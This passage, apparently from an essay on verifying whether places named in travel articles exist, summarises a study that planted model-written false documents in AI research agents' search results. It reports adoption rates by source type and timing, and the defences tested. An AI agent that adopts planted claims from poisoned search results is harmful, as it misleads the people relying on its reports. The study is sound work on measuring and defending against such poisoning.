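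Finding a record multiplies the odds that a place is real by *r/f*, which is 19 with the values used above for a popular hot spring (95% and 5%). But if the search results include the article being checked, a search will find a "record" of any place the article mentions, real or not. Then *f* is close to 1, *r/f* is about 1, and the record is no evidence that the place is real. The judge has to exclude the article and any copies of it before counting the remaining records.

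Zhu and colleagues measured how readily AI research agents accept such records. These agents plan their own searches, read the results and write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, the team chose a false conclusion and had the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it. The documents imitated papers, news stories, blogs and social media posts, and were attributed to institutions of high, medium or low standing. The team kept them off the public web and inserted them into the search results of two open-source agents, each tested with three different models.

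No report adopted the false conclusions when there were no false documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more false documents raised the share only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. A document's position in the search results hardly mattered either.

| Kind of false document | Reports that adopted its conclusion |
|---|---|
| Paper from an institution of high standing | 61.0% |
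| Paper from an institution of medium standing | 57.7% |
| Paper from an institution of low standing | 46.2% |
| Blog from an institution of high standing | 53.0% |
| News story from an institution of high standing | 44.0% |
| Social media post from an institution of high standing | 37.5% |

A small tour company's website is probably closest to a blog of low standing, a combination these results don't include. The source's standing mattered much more for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, which adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the source had high standing and in 8% when it had low standing. A well-designed agent might therefore have treated the tour company's page with caution.

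The timing of the false documents mattered most. When the agent received them at the start of its research, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it received them just before writing the report. Later searches can apparently undo the effect of early false documents. This is a concern for search judges because they may stop searching as soon as they find a page that seems to support a claim.

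Zhu and colleagues also split the adoption rate into two factors:

*share adopting = share retrieving a false document × share of those that adopt its conclusion*

One agent using the model Qwen3.5 retrieved a false document in 98% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. A search for an invented place would probably retrieve a false page about it nearly every time, because few other pages contain the name. The result would then depend on how often the agent adopts the page's conclusion, which ranged from 51% to 81% across the six combinations of agent and model. The most capable of the three models was not consistently the best at resisting false documents.

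### How well verification worked

Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every document, and the team kept only those that all five called misleading. If any verifier took a document for real, the team sent it back for rewriting and checked it again. Because a document needed all five verdicts to be included, the verifiers' agreement on the final collection does not show how many false pages they would catch in ordinary use, or how many genuine ones they would reject.

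The three models that powered the study's agents were also among its five verifiers. They rejected these documents when asked directly whether the contents were real, yet often accepted their conclusions while researching a report. Similarly, GPT-4 could solve the maths problems that it misjudged. A search judge may therefore do better if it assesses each page separately before using that page to decide whether the springs exist.

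The team tried two defences on one of the agents, which had adopted 60–76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. The range fell to 37–57% when the team told the agent to treat information as unverified until reliable sources confirmed it. It fell to 20–58% when a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim. Using both defences gave a range of 15–62%, and for one model the combination did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

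These figures may not carry over to travel writing, because the tasks were research questions and the documents were full of search terms and stated the false conclusion in the preview text. The experiment also does not show how often AI-written pages turn up as evidence in ordinary searches. Many such pages exist. Saeed and Razniewski alone have released their 1.3 million articles online, clearly labeled as machine-written, but anyone who copies one can leave out the label.

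Searching only recent pages could make checks on places less reliable. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* used a checker that accepted only documents from the past year, to avoid outdated evidence. The same limit could exclude a village playground's only web page, which may be ten years old, but let in the AI-written pages that might mislead a judge, since those are mostly new.

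### Whether two sources are really one

Zhu and colleagues instructed their agent to look for independent sources that don't merely repeat the same claim. If one record of a hot spring multiplies the odds that it is real by 19, a second record from someone who reached the same conclusion separately multiplies them by 19 again, for a total factor of 361. A second record copied from the first leaves the factor at 19.

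Gemini Deep Research seems not to have made this distinction. With one false document, it adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports, and with three, in 54%, although the same model had written all three to support the same claim.

To test whether sources are independent, a checker has to find out where each one got its information. Shared phrases, photographs or mistakes suggest copying, as does publication shortly after the first article. GeoNames takes much of its American data from GNIS, so entries in both may come from a single record. Language models make copying harder to spot because they can reword an article completely, and two models trained on the same false page could produce articles with no sentence in common.

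When Saeed and Razniewski searched beyond Wikipedia, they blocked it and the sites that copy it, and accepted evidence only from 133 chosen domains, such as encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies. They also searched using only the subject's name, so that the article's other claims couldn't influence the results. A list of approved sites would have excluded the tour company, but it would also exclude the village newsletter that mentions a playground. And if the subject is invented, its name is part of the invention, so searching for it tends to return pages that repeat the mistake. Searching by area and type of place avoids this.

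The most useful question is whether anyone behind a source has seen the place. Nobody behind the tour company's article had seen hot springs at Weldborough, so repeating the article elsewhere would have added no evidence for them. Several of the news reports that say the springs don't exist also rely on one person, Kristy Probert, so they are not fully independent of one another, but she knows the area first-hand.
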